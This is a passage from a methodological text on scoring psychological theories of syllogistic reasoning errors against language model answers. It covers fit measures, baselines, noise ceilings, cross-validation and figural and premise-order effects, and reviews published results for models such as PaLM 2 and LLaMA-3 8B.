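| Eac | Eca | Oac | Oca | NVC | Iac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 4 | 30 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

The simplest score is coverage, the share of answers that a theory predicts. Atmosphere predicts Oac and Oca, which make up 42% of the answers. Matching predicts Eac and Eca, which make up 50%. PHM predicts Eac and Oca, which make up 58%.

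The other scores compare the observed shares with predicted probabilities. To turn a set of *k* answers into probabilities, let *m* be the miss rate, the probability of an answer outside the set. Each named answer then has probability (1 − *m*)/*k* and each of the others *m*/(9 − *k*). The best-fitting *m* is the observed share of misses, which is 58% for atmosphere. With *pᵢ* for the predicted probability of answer *i*, *oᵢ* for its observed share and *nᵢ* for its count, the scores are

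- the correlation between the nine values of *pᵢ* and the nine values of *oᵢ*
- the root-mean-square error (RMSE), √(Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)² / 9)
- the log-likelihood, Σ *nᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the theory assigns to the whole series of answers. It is negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Prediction for EI1 | Answers named | Coverage | Correlation | RMSE in points | Log-likelihood |
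|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | all nine | 100% | undefined | 15.3 | −220 |
| Atmosphere | Oac, Oca | 42% | 0.35 | 14.3 | −210 |
| Matching | Eac, Eca | 50% | 0.49 | 13.3 | −201 |
| Matching with E, I and O tied | Eac, Eca, Iac, Ica | 53% | 0.13 | 15.2 | −218 |
| PHM, both answers | Eac, Oca | 58% | 0.63 | 11.9 | −190 |
| PHM, first answer only | Eac | 46% | 0.81 | 9.0 | −181 |
| Atmosphere or matching | Eac, Eca, Oac, Oca | 92% | 0.70 | 11.0 | −168 |

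**Coverage** rewards theories for naming more answers. Random guessing gets 100% because it names every answer. The tied version of matching gains three points of coverage over the ordinary version by adding two answers, one of which the model never gave. Its log-likelihood drops from −201 to −218, almost as low as that of guessing, because it spreads its probability over four answers. A theory that names four answers should be penalized this way relative to one that names two. The combined set in the last row also names four answers, but it has the best log-likelihood in the table because the model often gave three of them.

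Khemlani and Johnson-Laird penalise extra answers by adding correct rejections to hits, since a theory that predicted all nine answers would otherwise get a perfect score. On EI1, only Eac and Oac meet their 16% criterion for a reliable answer. Atmosphere, matching and PHM with both answers each have one hit and six correct rejections there, so they get the same score.

The ranking of theories can depend on how hits and correct rejections are weighted. In the meta-analysis, the verbal models theory, which holds that people repeatedly re-encode the premises, came first with 84% of its predictions correct. It predicted 63% of the reliable answers (hits) and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For the older version of mental-model theory, these rates were 95% and 74%. Weighting the two rates equally would put mental models ahead, at about 85% against 77%.

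**Correlation** ignores the size of the predicted differences. Atmosphere's correlation on EI1 would be 0.35 whether the theory gave Oac and Oca 50% each or 12% each. Across all 576 combinations of premise pair and answer, a theory can also get a high correlation largely by predicting which answers almost nobody gives.

**RMSE** takes size into account, but it favours cautious predictions. If atmosphere allowed no misses and gave Oac and Oca 50% each, its error would be 21 points, compared with 15.3 for random guessing. Squaring the errors also makes the most common answers dominate the score, which is why PHM's first answer has the lowest error in the table. It predicts Eac exactly, but gives Oac less than 7% when the true share is 30%.

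**Log-likelihood** penalizes that mistake heavily, because each of the 30 Oac answers counts against the theory. However, a single answer with a predicted probability of zero makes the score minus infinity. Adding a miss rate prevents this but can reward a theory for being wrong. For example, a theory that names Aac and Aca, which the model never gave, has a best-fitting miss rate of 100%. It then spreads all its probability over the other seven answers and scores −195, which is better than matching. The miss rate therefore shouldn't exceed 1 − *k*/9, the rate that guessing would produce. With this limit, the theory scores −220, the same as guessing.

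Log-likelihood also exaggerates certainty when the answers aren't independent. The log-likelihood difference of about 9 between matching and atmosphere means the data are roughly 6,000 times as probable under matching. But if shared word triples make the 100 answers worth only 20 independent ones, the difference should be divided by five, which reduces that factor to about 6. Bootstrapping over triples is a safer way to check how stable the difference is.

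Errors in coding a theory can matter more than any of this. With a simplified attachment rule, PHM's second answer to EI1 is Oac instead of Oca, which would raise its coverage from 58% to 76% and its log-likelihood from −190 to −154, easily the best in the table. Researchers should therefore publish the predicted answers for all 64 pairs alongside the scores.

### Scoring errors separately

A theory of reasoning errors can score well by predicting correct answers that a model reached in some other way. Bertolazzi and colleagues calculate that atmosphere predicts 62.5% of all valid conclusions (30 of 48) and matching predicts 46%. A language model that worked out every valid conclusion by formal logic would therefore seem to follow atmosphere most of the time on the valid pairs.

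Removing the correct answers avoids this. On EI1, the only valid answer is Oca. Without its 12 responses, 88 errors remain:

| Theory | Wrong answers named | Coverage of errors | Log-likelihood of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | all eight | 100% | −183 |
| Atmosphere | Oac | 34% | −169 |
| Matching | Eac, Eca | 57% | −163 |
| PHM | Eac | 52% | −143 |

When only errors are scored, matching has higher coverage than PHM, although PHM was ahead when all answers counted. But matching predicts two of the eight possible wrong answers and PHM only one, and PHM still has the better log-likelihood. So it helps to score errors separately and to correct for the number of answers each theory predicts.

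*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used this approach with a different kind of reasoning problem. It generated problems on which a formal theory of human reasoning predicts particular fallacies, then checked how many of the language models' errors matched the predicted fallacies. The share of matching errors rose with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. An overall score would have mixed this trend with differences in accuracy.

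The disadvantage is that there may be few errors to score. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that LLaMA-3 8B gave 86 wrong conclusions out of 268 on the valid pairs, and 48 out of 329 after they trained it on syllogisms. If a theory covers 60% of the errors, the standard error is about 5 points with 86 errors and 7 points with 48. The true uncertainty is larger, since errors on the same premise pair are often the same error repeated. Researchers should give the number of errors and the number of premise pairs they came from next to every percentage.

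On the 37 invalid pairs, any answer other than "no valid conclusion" (NVC) is an error. A language model that almost never answers NVC will make most of its errors on these pairs, so a pooled error score will mainly reflect them. Scoring valid and invalid pairs separately shows whether a theory explains the errors on both.

### Baselines

A theory's score means little until one knows what simpler predictions would achieve on the same data.

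**Uniform guessing** gives each answer a probability of one ninth, so it is very easy to beat. A slightly better baseline predicts the language model's average response distribution for every premise pair. This captures a general preference for "some" conclusions, or a reluctance to answer NVC, without using the premises.

**A logically perfect reasoner** gives only valid answers, split equally when there are several. On the invented EI1 data, it covers 12% of the answers, and its log-likelihood of −220 is no better than guessing. It can fit recent language models much better. Poddar and colleagues found that current models judge formal validity very well but struggle to judge whether a conclusion is plausible in natural language. If a model is right nearly every time, perfect logic with a small rate of random errors may describe it better than any theory of human error.

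**The human distribution** tests whether a theory adds anything beyond general similarity to people. Eisape and colleagues compared language models with both human responses and perfect logic. If the table of human answers predicts a language model's answers better than atmosphere does, the model may have human-like errors that atmosphere doesn't explain. If atmosphere predicts them better, the model may be applying a rule more consistently than people do. On EI1, the 30 invented Oac answers would lower the human baseline's score, since at most 4% of the students' answers were Oac. Some of the published percentages are zero, so this baseline needs a small share of uniform guessing before its log-likelihood can be calculated.

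**The most frequent answer** is the baseline for studies that predict one answer at a time. *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research* (Riesterer, Brand and Ragni, 2020) tested models on the 139 people in the online experiment. For each pair, the baseline predicted that a person would give the most common answer among the other 138, and it was right 45% of the time. No theory that gives everyone the same answer can be expected to do better, because the most common answer is by definition the best single guess for the group. The same limit applies to repeated samples from a language model. In the invented EI1 data, 46% of the answers are Eac, so the limit is 46%.

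Bischofberger and Ragni show how much a theory's score can depend on its implementation. They scored each theory in two ways on the same 139 people. First, they used Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's published list and chose at random among the answers it gives. Second, they used a program that they fitted to 33 other people and adjusted after each answer from the person they were testing.

| Theory | Published list | Fitted program |
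|---|---|---|
| Matching | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| Atmosphere | 24.2% | 23.8% |
| Conversion | 31.8% | 35.6% |
| PHM | 20.6% | 42.4% |

PHM rose from below atmosphere to nearly level with the most frequent answer, which scored 43.2%. The published list puts PHM at a disadvantage because it treats the theory's second answer as being as likely as the first, although people give it much less often. Matching has no parameters, so its improvement came from using the original paper's predictions instead of the list. Researchers who find that PHM fits a language model poorly should therefore check whether they tested the theory or only the list.

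### The noise ceiling

Even the true theory wouldn't fit perfectly, because the observed shares come from a limited number of answers. The best fit it could reach is the noise ceiling. For independent answers, sampling alone produces an expected RMSE of about

√(Σ *oᵢ*(1 − *oᵢ*) / 9*n*),

where *n* is the number of answers. For the EI1 data, this comes to 2.7 percentage points with 100 answers and 5.0 with 30. Atmosphere's error of 14.3 points is therefore far too large to blame on sampling.

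The highest possible log-likelihood is the one the observed shares themselves would get, which is −136 here. The true theory would usually score a few points lower, because the observed shares also fit the random variation in the sample. Even the best prediction in the EI1 table scores much lower, at −168.

With a full dataset, splitting the word triples into two random halves gives a ceiling on the correlation a theory could be expected to reach, and this ceiling allows for dependence among the samples. If the response distributions from the two halves have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the complete data is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and the ceiling is the square root of that. For example, an *r* of 0.90 gives a ceiling of 0.97. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable. Splitting the samples within each triple would give a higher ceiling, but it would apply only to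 those particular words.

Some researchers have instead estimated the ceiling from the accuracy of trained models. Bischofberger and Ragni cite neural networks whose accuracy in predicting individual people's answers levelled off at roughly 50%. Riesterer and colleagues used recommender systems, which predict a person's answer from people who gave similar answers to other problems. These systems were hardly more accurate than predicting the most frequent answer to each problem. To see how much noise would explain this, Riesterer and colleagues created 256 artificial reasoners and replaced a growing share of their answers with random ones. Judging by the recommenders' accuracy, close to half of the human data was indistinguishable from noise.

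This doesn't mean that half the human answers were random. The artificial reasoners used different theories for different figures, but the recommenders lacked this information. When Riesterer and colleagues added it, accuracy rose far above its earlier level, even when much of the data was noise. So a learned model can miss a real pattern. A ceiling based on repeated measurements doesn't have this problem.

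### Free parameters and held-out pairs

A theory with more adjustable parameters can fit better by adapting to chance features of the data. Two common corrections are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. With *k* now standing for the number of parameters, *n* for the number of answers and *L* for the log-likelihood, they are

AIC = 2*k* − 2*L* and BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2*L*,

and the lower value is better. Consider PHM on EI1 again. With only its first answer and a miss rate, it has one parameter. Adding the second answer with its own fitted share makes two parameters and improves the log-likelihood from −181.3 to −179.3. AIC falls from 364.6 to 362.7, which favours the addition. BIC rises from 367.2 to 367.9, which is slightly against it. A single premise pair can't settle whether the second answer is worth a parameter, but the same calculation over all 64 pairs might.

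Both criteria measure a theory's flexibility only by its number of parameters, which can be misleading. For example, Bischofberger and Ragni required PHM's four confidence values to follow the order that its max-heuristic predicts, from A down to O. This rules out most of the patterns that the unrestricted version could fit but leaves the number of parameters the same. Neither criterion accounts for choices researchers made after looking at the data, such as which version of matching to use.

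Testing on held-out premise pairs is more direct. In this form of cross-validation, researchers estimate the parameters on some of the pairs, predict the response distributions for the rest, and repeat this until each pair has been in the test set once. Holding out samples instead of pairs is a much weaker test, because a program that memorised the distribution for each pair would do well on new samples of the same pairs but could not predict responses to a new pair.

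IA1 and AI2 are the same problem with the premises swapped, and 56 of the 64 pairs form 28 such sets of twins. The other eight keep the same form when their premises are swapped. With random folds, a theory or network will often be trained on one twin and tested on the other, so keeping twins together gives a stricter test. Holding out a whole row of the mood table, such as all eight pairs with an E and an I premise, is stricter still. It shows whether the parameters that fit the pairs on which the theories agree also predict the pairs on which they differ.

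### Anthony's networks as a learned baseline

Anthony trained small neural networks to predict the nine answer shares from a description of the two premises. These networks are a useful comparison for any theory tested on the human meta-analysis. The simplest has one layer of 64 units between input and output and 2,505 adjustable parameters. Its design doesn't draw on atmosphere, informativeness or mental models.

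His other design, inspired by mReasoner, has two pathways. The "intuition" pathway has only four units. The "deliberation" pathway contains five small groups of units, which Anthony calls states, and learns how much weight to give each state for each syllogism. Despite its name, the deliberation pathway doesn't build mental models or search for counterexamples. He tested all three networks by five-fold cross-validation, in which each network trains on about 51 premise pairs and predicts the other 13 or so.

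| Network | Parameters | Correlation on held-out pairs | 95% interval | RMSE in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2,505 | 0.71 | 0.63–0.78 | 13.0 |
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.73 | 0.66–0.79 | 11.6 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.82 | 0.76–0.86 | 10.3 |

The deliberation pathway did better than the intuition pathway in all five folds (*p* = 0.01). It did better than the plain network in four folds but lost the other by 0.73 to 0.85, and the test across folds gave *p* = 0.19. The human-inspired structure therefore hasn't yet been shown to be reliably better than a generic network. The result doesn't show that the two are equally good either, because five folds provide little power to detect a difference.

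The plain network's results also make mReasoner's fit look less impressive. mReasoner reached a correlation of 0.80 and an RMSE of 13 points when fitted to all 64 pairs. The plain network had a lower correlation on pairs it hadn't seen, but essentially the same RMSE. The two measures can differ in this way because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A direct comparison would require fitting mReasoner on Anthony's training pairs and testing it on the same held-out ones. mReasoner might do well on that test, since having only four parameters limits how much it can overfit.

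A single correlation also doesn't show which answers a network gets wrong. For NVC, the held-out correlation was 0.46 for the plain network and 0.71 for the deliberation pathway. For Aca, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.22. Anthony attributes the poor results for Aca to its rarity. Nearly half of the human answers to AA2 were Aca, but people seldom gave it elsewhere, so a network trained without AA2 has little chance to learn when the answer is common.

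Anthony also ran ablations, removing the five states one at a time from a trained deliberation pathway without retraining it, and measured its predictions on 13 held-out pairs.

| State removed | Correlation on 13 held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| State 1 | 0.73 |
| State 2 | 0.74 |
| State 3 | 0.85 |
| State 4 | 0.26 |
| State 5 | 0.55 |

State 1 mostly produced Oac answers, and removing it roughly doubled the error on Oac. State 4 accounted for most of the network's performance, and state 3 for almost none. In five further runs with different random starts and splits, the network again relied on a few of its states, but different states filled these roles each time. The ablations are good evidence of how this network makes its predictions, but they don't show that people have corresponding stages, because a network can reproduce human answers through a different process.

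For a language model, the equivalent baseline is a small network trained on that model's own response distributions and tested on held-out pairs. If a cognitive theory can't match this baseline, the answers contain regularities that the theory misses. If the theory does better with far fewer parameters, that counts strongly in its favour. With only 51 training pairs, a single network may train poorly and be too easy to beat, so it makes sense to try several small networks and average each over several random starts.

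### Recovery tests on simulated data

None of these scores shows whether the whole procedure can identify the right theory. A recovery test does this with simulated answers, for which the researchers know the true theory. It has four steps:

1. Choose one theory and set its parameters, such as atmosphere with an 18% guessing rate and a 20% NVC rate.
2. Simulate the same number of answers to each premise pair as the real study collected, including the dependence between answers that share a word triple.
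3. Fit every candidate theory to the simulated answers and record which one wins.
4. Repeat this several hundred times for each theory, and tabulate how often each one wins when it is true and when it isn't.

With the parameters in step 1, each independent answer to a pair with an E and an I premise raises the log-likelihood of atmosphere relative to matching by 1.7 on average, so ten such answers would usually be enough to separate the two theories. An answer to a pair with an A premise doesn't change this difference, so a study that used only those pairs couldn't separate the theories by mood, however many answers it collected.

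Scoring is harder when no candidate is entirely right. Riesterer and colleagues' artificial reasoners are a good model for this, since each could follow atmosphere, matching, conversion or formal logic depending on the figure. A language model might also switch strategy from sample to sample. If it followed atmosphere half the time and matching the other half, the winner would depend largely on chance, and the table from step 4 should show a nearly even split. The simulations should also include a perfect reasoner that makes random slips. If atmosphere regularly wins on those data, a win on the real data isn't evidence that the language model uses it.

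The same simulations can test whether a fit recovers the simulated reasoners' parameters. This test matters most for mReasoner, because repeated fits to the same students gave similar values only for its search probability. If simulated reasoners with mental models of very different sizes produce the same size estimate, researchers shouldn't interpret that estimate for a language model, however good the overall fit.

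## Testing for figural and ordering effects

Atmosphere, matching and conversion predict the mood of a conclusion, but not whether it runs from a to c or from c to a. People's answers show a strong pattern in direction, called the figural effect. In an experiment that Philip Johnson-Laird and Mark Steedman published in 1978, 20 people saw IA1, "some artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists". As Khemlani and Johnson-Laird report, 15 answered "some artists are chemists" and two gave the converse. For AI2, the same problem with its premises swapped, 16 conclusions ran from c to a and one from a to c. The effect also appeared in invalid conclusions. When the only valid conclusion ran in the preferred direction, about 80% of answers were correct, compared with about 20% when it ran the other way.

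### What the theories predict

| Theory | Figure 1 (only a is a subject) | Figure 2 (only c is a subject) | Figure 3 (a and c are both subjects) | Figure 4 (neither is a subject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, matching, conversion | no preference | no preference | no preference | no preference |
| PHM, first answer | a to c | c to a | starts with the end term of the less informative premise | starts with the end term of the more informative premise |
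| mReasoner | a to c | c to a | random | random |

The predictions of the probability heuristics model (PHM) follow from its attachment rule. The conclusion starts with the subject of the less informative premise if that subject is an end term, and otherwise with the end term of the other premise. The conclusion therefore starts with a in figure 1 and with c in figure 2, whichever premise is less informative. In figure 3 both end terms are subjects, so the first term comes from the less informative premise. In figure 4 neither end term is a subject, so the first term comes from the more informative premise.

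Mental-model theory ties the order of terms in the conclusion to the way people combine the premises, but its proponents' explanations have changed. The 1978 paper proposed that the terms have an intrinsic order in the mental representation. In 1984 Johnson-Laird and Bruno Bara attributed the effect to working memory, which they said works on a "first in, first out" basis. In figure 1 the two mentions of the middle term are adjacent, so the premises join directly, a enters memory first, and the conclusion starts with a. In figure 2 it is easiest to begin with the second premise, c–b, and then add b–a, so c enters first. In figures 3 and 4 people have to turn one premise round, and either order can result. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird prefer a later account, by Klaus Oberauer and colleagues, based on the meaning of the premises.

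If joining the premises takes effort, the figure should also affect how hard a problem is. Stupple and Ball (2007), in *Figural Effects in a Syllogistic Evaluation Paradigm*, distinguish this effect on difficulty from the figure's effect on the order of terms in a conclusion. A study of language models can find either effect without the other.

The figural effect can also be explained without mental models. *The Figural Effect and a Graphical Algorithm for Syllogistic Reasoning* describes it as a preference for conclusions in which the terms keep their grammatical status. "Artists" is the subject of its premise in IA1 and stays the subject of the conclusion. Copying a premise and replacing one word can produce this result. Given "some artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", replacing "bakers" with "chemists" in the first premise gives "some artists are chemists". Khemlani and Johnson-Laird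 describe a study in which Marilyn Ford asked 20 people to think aloud, and eight of them used such substitutions. A language model could do the same, so a figural effect is weak evidence that the model combines premises as mental-model theory describes.

A fit that uses Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's published list of predictions can miss the figural effect altogether. For the older version of mental-model theory, the list includes both Iac and Ica for IA1 and for AI2, because the theory's program drew conclusions in both directions. mReasoner does predict the effect, but only because the term order is built into its rules.

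### The logical baseline

Before attributing a preference to the figure, one needs to know what a perfect reasoner would do. Suppose it chooses evenly among the valid conclusions. Figure 1 has six valid pairs, and the shares of their valid conclusions that run from a to c are

| AA1 | AE1 | IA1 | IE1 | EA1 | EI1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 44% |

The same calculation gives 44% from c to a for figure 2, and exactly 50% for figures 3 and 4. Logic alone would therefore produce a slight bias in the opposite direction to the figural effect. A reasoner that always preferred the strongest valid conclusion would show no figural effect, with 50% in each direction in every figure.

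But accuracy limits how large the effect can be. In figure 1, only c-to-a conclusions are valid for EA1 and EI1, so a perfectly accurate reasoner can give at most four of its six conclusions (67%) in the a-to-c direction. A language model that becomes more accurate may seem to lose its figural effect because validity determines the order of more of its answers.

Conclusions in moods I and E avoid this problem because, unlike those in A and O, they keep their meaning when their terms are swapped. One order is therefore valid whenever the other is, and a preference between them can't come from logic. This also holds when both are invalid, so the responses of a language model that never answers "no valid conclusion" (NVC) are still usable.

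### How term order causes errors

Pairs with an E and an I premise show the cost of the effect most clearly. Reversing the terms of either premise leaves its meaning unchanged, so EI1, EI2, EI3 and EI4 are the same problem logically, and Oca is the only valid answer to all four. The IE pairs are likewise the same problem in four figures, with Oac as the answer. In the meta-analysis, the percentages of correct answers were

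| Moods | Valid answer | Figure 1 | Figure 2 | Figure 3 | Figure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, then I | Oca | 8% | 37% | 21% | 15% |
| I, then E | Oac | 44% | 13% | 20% | 28% |

Accuracy is highest where the figure favours the direction of the valid answer, and lowest where it favours the opposite one.

On EA1, "no artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists", the only valid conclusion also goes against the order of terms that the figure favors, but that explains only part of the errors. EA4 replaces the first premise with the equivalent "no bakers are artists". Figure 4 creates no comparable bias toward one order, yet only 9% of answers to EA4 were correct, compared with 3% for EA1. Most people chose a conclusion in mood E for both pairs, which is wrong in either order. The change of figure mainly affected which wrong answer they gave, with the share of Eac falling from 71% to 45% and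 that of Eca rising from 11% to 21%.

The same comparison would help with language models. Eisape and colleagues found that PaLM 2 did very badly on EA1 at every size, and that its accuracy could fall as the models grew. If a model does much better on EA4, term order is a large part of the problem. If it does equally badly on both, the choice of mood is the more likely cause.

### The effect in PaLM 2 and Llama 2

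Eisape and colleagues added up the responses to all the syllogisms in figure 1, did the same for figure 2, and converted each total into shares. For each figure, the size of the effect is

|P(a-c) − P(c-a)|,

where P(a-c) is the share of conclusions that run from a to c. All four sizes of PaLM 2 showed the effect in the human direction, and all showed it somewhat more strongly than people did. There was no clear trend with size, and the largest model had a slightly weaker effect than the second largest. The three Llama 2 models also showed the human direction. This is notable because Llama 2 otherwise resembled people much less than PaLM 2 did.

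The direction is the more convincing part of this result because the preference reversed between the two figures. A general habit of starting with a would have produced a-to-c conclusions in both. The garbled Oca option in the printed prompt could not explain the reversal either. If it kept the program from counting some Oca answers, it would have lowered the c-to-a share in both figures, exaggerating the effect in figure 1 but weakening it in figure 2.

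The comparison of sizes is less secure, partly because taking the absolute value removes the sign. A perfect reasoner that chooses evenly among valid conclusions would score 0.11 (roughly 56% minus 44%) in each figure, even though its preference runs against the figural effect. The paper plots the direction separately, but a signed score would avoid the problem.

NVC answers can also change the score. Suppose someone gives 60% a-to-c conclusions, 15% c-to-a conclusions and 25% NVC. The effect is 0.45 if the total includes NVC and 0.60 if it doesn't. The paper's description doesn't specify which calculation it used. Since PaLM 2 almost never answered NVC and people often did, including NVC would make the human effect look smaller relative to PaLM 2's.

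Third, the sampling method may have exaggerated the models' preferences. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens them, and keeping only the top answer for each word triple could raise the difference between Iac and Ica from 0.20 (a 60–40 preference) to 1. The human data went through neither step, so the "moderately larger" effect in PaLM 2 could come entirely from the method.

### Separating the figure from first mention

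A language model might start its conclusion with artists because "artists" is the subject of its premise, because it is the first end term in the prompt, or because the model finds sentences about artists more natural. It might also just pick the first acceptable option in the list. **Swapping the premises** separates the first two explanations:

| What determines the first term | "Some artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists" | "All bakers are chemists; some artists are bakers" |
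|---|---|---|
| Being the subject of its premise | artists | artists |
| Being mentioned first | artists | chemists |
| Being mentioned last | chemists | artists |
| A preference for the word "artists" | artists | artists |

Swapping the premises turns IA1 into AI2, so the code for "some artists are chemists" changes from Iac to Ica even though the sentence is the same. Analysts who compare codes rather than words can easily mistake this for a change of answer.

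**Relabelling the terms** separates the effect of grammatical role from a preference for particular words. Each triple should appear a second time with the words for a and c exchanged, so that "chemists" replaces "artists" and vice versa. This matters most when the words are related, as with nested categories, where a model may tend to put the narrower one first whatever the figure. Bertolazzi and colleagues generated 4,000 pseudo-words for training and worked examples, and a similar list would provide neutral terms for an ordering test.

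Shuffling the options prevents a fixed list from favouring one direction, but it can also hide how the model chooses. A model that reasons well may recognise that Iac and Ica are both valid and choose whichever comes first. On average, this produces the same 50–50 split as having no preference. Comparing prompts that list Iac before Ica with those that list it after would reveal this order effect.

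Figures 3 and 4 are useful because both end terms have the same grammatical role. They are subjects in figure 3 and predicates in figure 4, so keeping each term's role can't determine their order in the conclusion. If a model still starts every conclusion with *a*, the most likely reason is that the premises mention *a* before the other end term. If the order depends on the moods of the premises, PHM's attachment rule may explain it.

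Eight premise pairs are enough to run all these tests: IA1, AI2, AE1, EA2, AE3, EA3, AI4 and IA4. Each has a valid I or E conclusion in both orders, so a model that makes no errors can still prefer one order. The eight also form four sets of two that differ only in premise order. With 30 word triples and the end terms exchanged in half the prompts, the full design takes 8 × 30 × 2 = 480 prompts, each sampled once.

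The analysis is simple. For each set of twins, take the term that PHM predicts will come first. Let *s*₁ be the share of I or E conclusions that start with it when its premise comes first, and *s*₂ the share when its premise comes second. Then

attachment effect = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 − 50%

first-mention effect = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2.

In figures 1 and 2 the attachment effect is the figural effect, because the predicted term is always the one that is the subject of its premise. Applied to the percentages in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's table, the formulas give

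| Twins | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Attachment effect | First-mention effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA1 and AI2 | 93% | 78% | 36 points | 8 points |
| AE1 and EA2 | 91% | 65% | 28 points | 13 points |
| EA3 and AE3 | 79% | 59% | 19 points | 10 points |
| AI4 and IA4 | 65% | 46% | 5 points | 10 points |

People therefore show both effects. The first-mention effect is similar in all four rows, but the attachment effect depends heavily on the figure. In figures 1 and 2, the attachment effect is about two to five times as large as the first-mention effect. In figure 3, people tend to start with the subject of the less informative premise. PHM predicts this, but mReasoner does not, because it chooses at random there. Figure 4 gives little support for PHM, because the five-point difference is less than twice its standard error of about three, and people preferred to start with *a* for both twins.

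The pattern also has exceptions outside these eight pairs. On EE2, which has no valid conclusion, 28% of answers were Eac and 22% were Eca, although figure 2 should make Eca more common. For a language model whose shares are close to 0% or 100%, the two formulas should use log odds instead of percentages, because a preference near its limit can't grow much in percentage points.

### Premise order in newer models

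There appears to be no published repeat of Eisape and colleagues' measure on newer models. The closest recent evidence concerns accuracy instead of term order. Ando and Mineshima (2026), in *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?*, gave 285 syllogisms to two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Each problem included a conclusion, and the model had to classify it as following from the premises, contradicting them or neither. They number the figures in the Scholastic way. In the psychologists' numbering, the accuracies for problems without diagrams or logical notation were

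| Figure | Ando and Mineshima's number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 82.7% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 89.8% | 69.5% |

Both models did best in figure 2. The conclusions in the printed examples all run from c to a, as Scholastic tradition requires. If the rest do too, the figural effect would make figure 2 the easiest, because it favors conclusions from c to a, and figure 1 the hardest. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this pattern exactly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fit less well because its accuracy was lowest in figure 3.

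A different mix of problems in each figure could also produce such differences. GPT-4o-mini was right on 81% of the conclusions that followed from the premises, all of those that contradicted them, and only 25% of those that did neither. A figure with more "neither" problems would look harder even if term order had no influence. If the other two types were equally common within each figure, "neither" problems would have to make up about 2% of figure 2 and 49% of figure 1 to fully explain GPT-4o-mini's results. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. The dataset is public, so researchers could compare the figures within each type of problem.

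Poddar and colleagues wrote a second version of each of their 40 syllogisms with the premises swapped. The share of syllogisms that get the same verdict in both versions would measure how sensitive a model is to premise order. It wouldn't show which term order the model prefers, because the problem already gives the conclusion.

Studies of other kinds of reasoning suggest that premise order can strongly affect results. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, reversing the premises significantly reduced the predicted fallacies in most of the models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a specific premise with a general one that allows exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of argument, putting the specific premise first raised the score of Code Llama 13B, an open model from Meta, from 0%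 to about 80%, but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. On another type, the order that improved scores when the prompt had no worked examples often lowered them when examples were included. An ordering effect measured in one model, or with one prompt, may therefore not hold for another.

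## What published fits have found

Which theory best predicts a language model's errors depends on the model. In 2024, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that atmosphere theory predicts most of the errors that LLaMA-3 8B makes when it reasons step by step, but does no better than chance on the smaller Pythia-1.4B. After they trained LLaMA-3 8B on syllogisms, many of its remaining errors were "no valid conclusion" (NVC) answers to premise pairs that do have a valid conclusion, and atmosphere theory never predicts NVC. They believed they were the first to study language models with such theories. The evidence for other models is less direct, and the most accurate recent models make too few errors to test any theory.

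### Atmosphere in LLaMA-3 8B and Pythia-1.4B

For each premise pair, Bertolazzi and colleagues measured coverage on ten syllogisms with true premises. They tested each model in four settings. In the first, the model reasoned step by step without worked examples. In the second, the prompt included five examples in nonsense words, taken from other premise pairs. In the third, the five nonsense examples came from the same pair as the problem. In the fourth, the researchers had further trained (fine-tuned) the model on nonsense syllogisms of all 64 forms.

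The table gives atmosphere's coverage in each setting and the number of problems on which the model's first answer was wrong.

| Model and setting | Errors covered, invalid pairs | Wrong first answers (of 370) | Errors covered, valid pairs | Wrong first answers (of 270) | Correct answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, step by step | 83% | 367 | 63% | 98 | 92% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, examples from other pairs | 62% | 369 | 25% | 113 | 62% |
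| LLaMA-3 8B, examples from the same pair | 48% | 366 | 32% | 73 | 64% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 0% | 1 | 13% | 51 | 65% |
| Pythia-1.4B, step by step | 24% | 369 | 12% | 226 | 70% |
| Pythia-1.4B, examples from other pairs | 18% | 367 | 8% | 223 | 61% |
| Pythia-1.4B, examples from the same pair | 13% | 358 | 9% | 196 | 61% |
| Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned | 97% | 36 | 18% | 101 | 54% |
| Random choice among the eight conclusions | 25% | | 14% | | 63% |

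The last row is a baseline calculated by counting conclusions. For an invalid pair, all eight conclusions are wrong and atmosphere predicts two of them, so a random error has a 25% chance of matching. Across the 27 valid pairs, atmosphere predicts 30 of the 48 valid conclusions (62.5%) and 24 of the 168 wrong ones (14%).

Against this baseline, LLaMA-3 8B's step-by-step answers fit atmosphere theory very well, while Pythia's don't fit it at all. Pythia's 70% coverage of correct answers is only seven points above the 63% that random guessing would reach.

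The number of wrong first answers indicates roughly how much data is behind each percentage. It isn't the exact denominator, because coverage includes every conclusion the model wrote. On valid pairs, atmosphere predicted 54 of the 86 wrong conclusions LLaMA-3 8B wrote when working step by step, and six of the 48 it wrote after fine-tuning. The 0% for invalid pairs in the fine-tuned row means very little, because the model's first answer was wrong only once.

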